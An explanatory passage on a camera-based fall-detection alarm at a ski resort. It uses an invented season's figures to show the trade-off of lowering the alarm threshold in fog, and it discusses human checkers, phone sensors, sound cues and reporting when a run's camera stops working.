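When visibility is poor but the video is still usable, the alarm can lower its threshold and send its alerts to a person to check. Suppose, in the same invented season, that this cuts missed falls in fog from 60 to 15 and raises wrongly flagged turns from 99 to 396. Staff check 297 more false alarms to catch 45 more falls, or fewer than seven extra false alarms per extra fall. The alarm's accuracy in fog drops from 98.4% to 95.9%, even though it is far more useful.

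Fog hides the same detail from a human checker as from the model. But the checker can watch for longer than a clip lasts, and someone who hasn't moved for half a minute is easier to spot than a buckled knee.

When the outline disappears too, the resort needs another source of information. Motion sensors in skiers' phones are one option, but only for people who have agreed to share the data. Sound worked surprisingly well for recognizing 50 actions in Kinetics, but that test wasn't limited to windy, snowy settings, so the result may not carry over to a ski slope.

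The system should also report when it has stopped covering a run. If the display just shows no alarms, the patrol will reasonably assume nobody has fallen and may send its people elsewhere. A notice that a run's camera has been out of use since 10:40 lets the patrol send someone down or close the run until the fog lifts.
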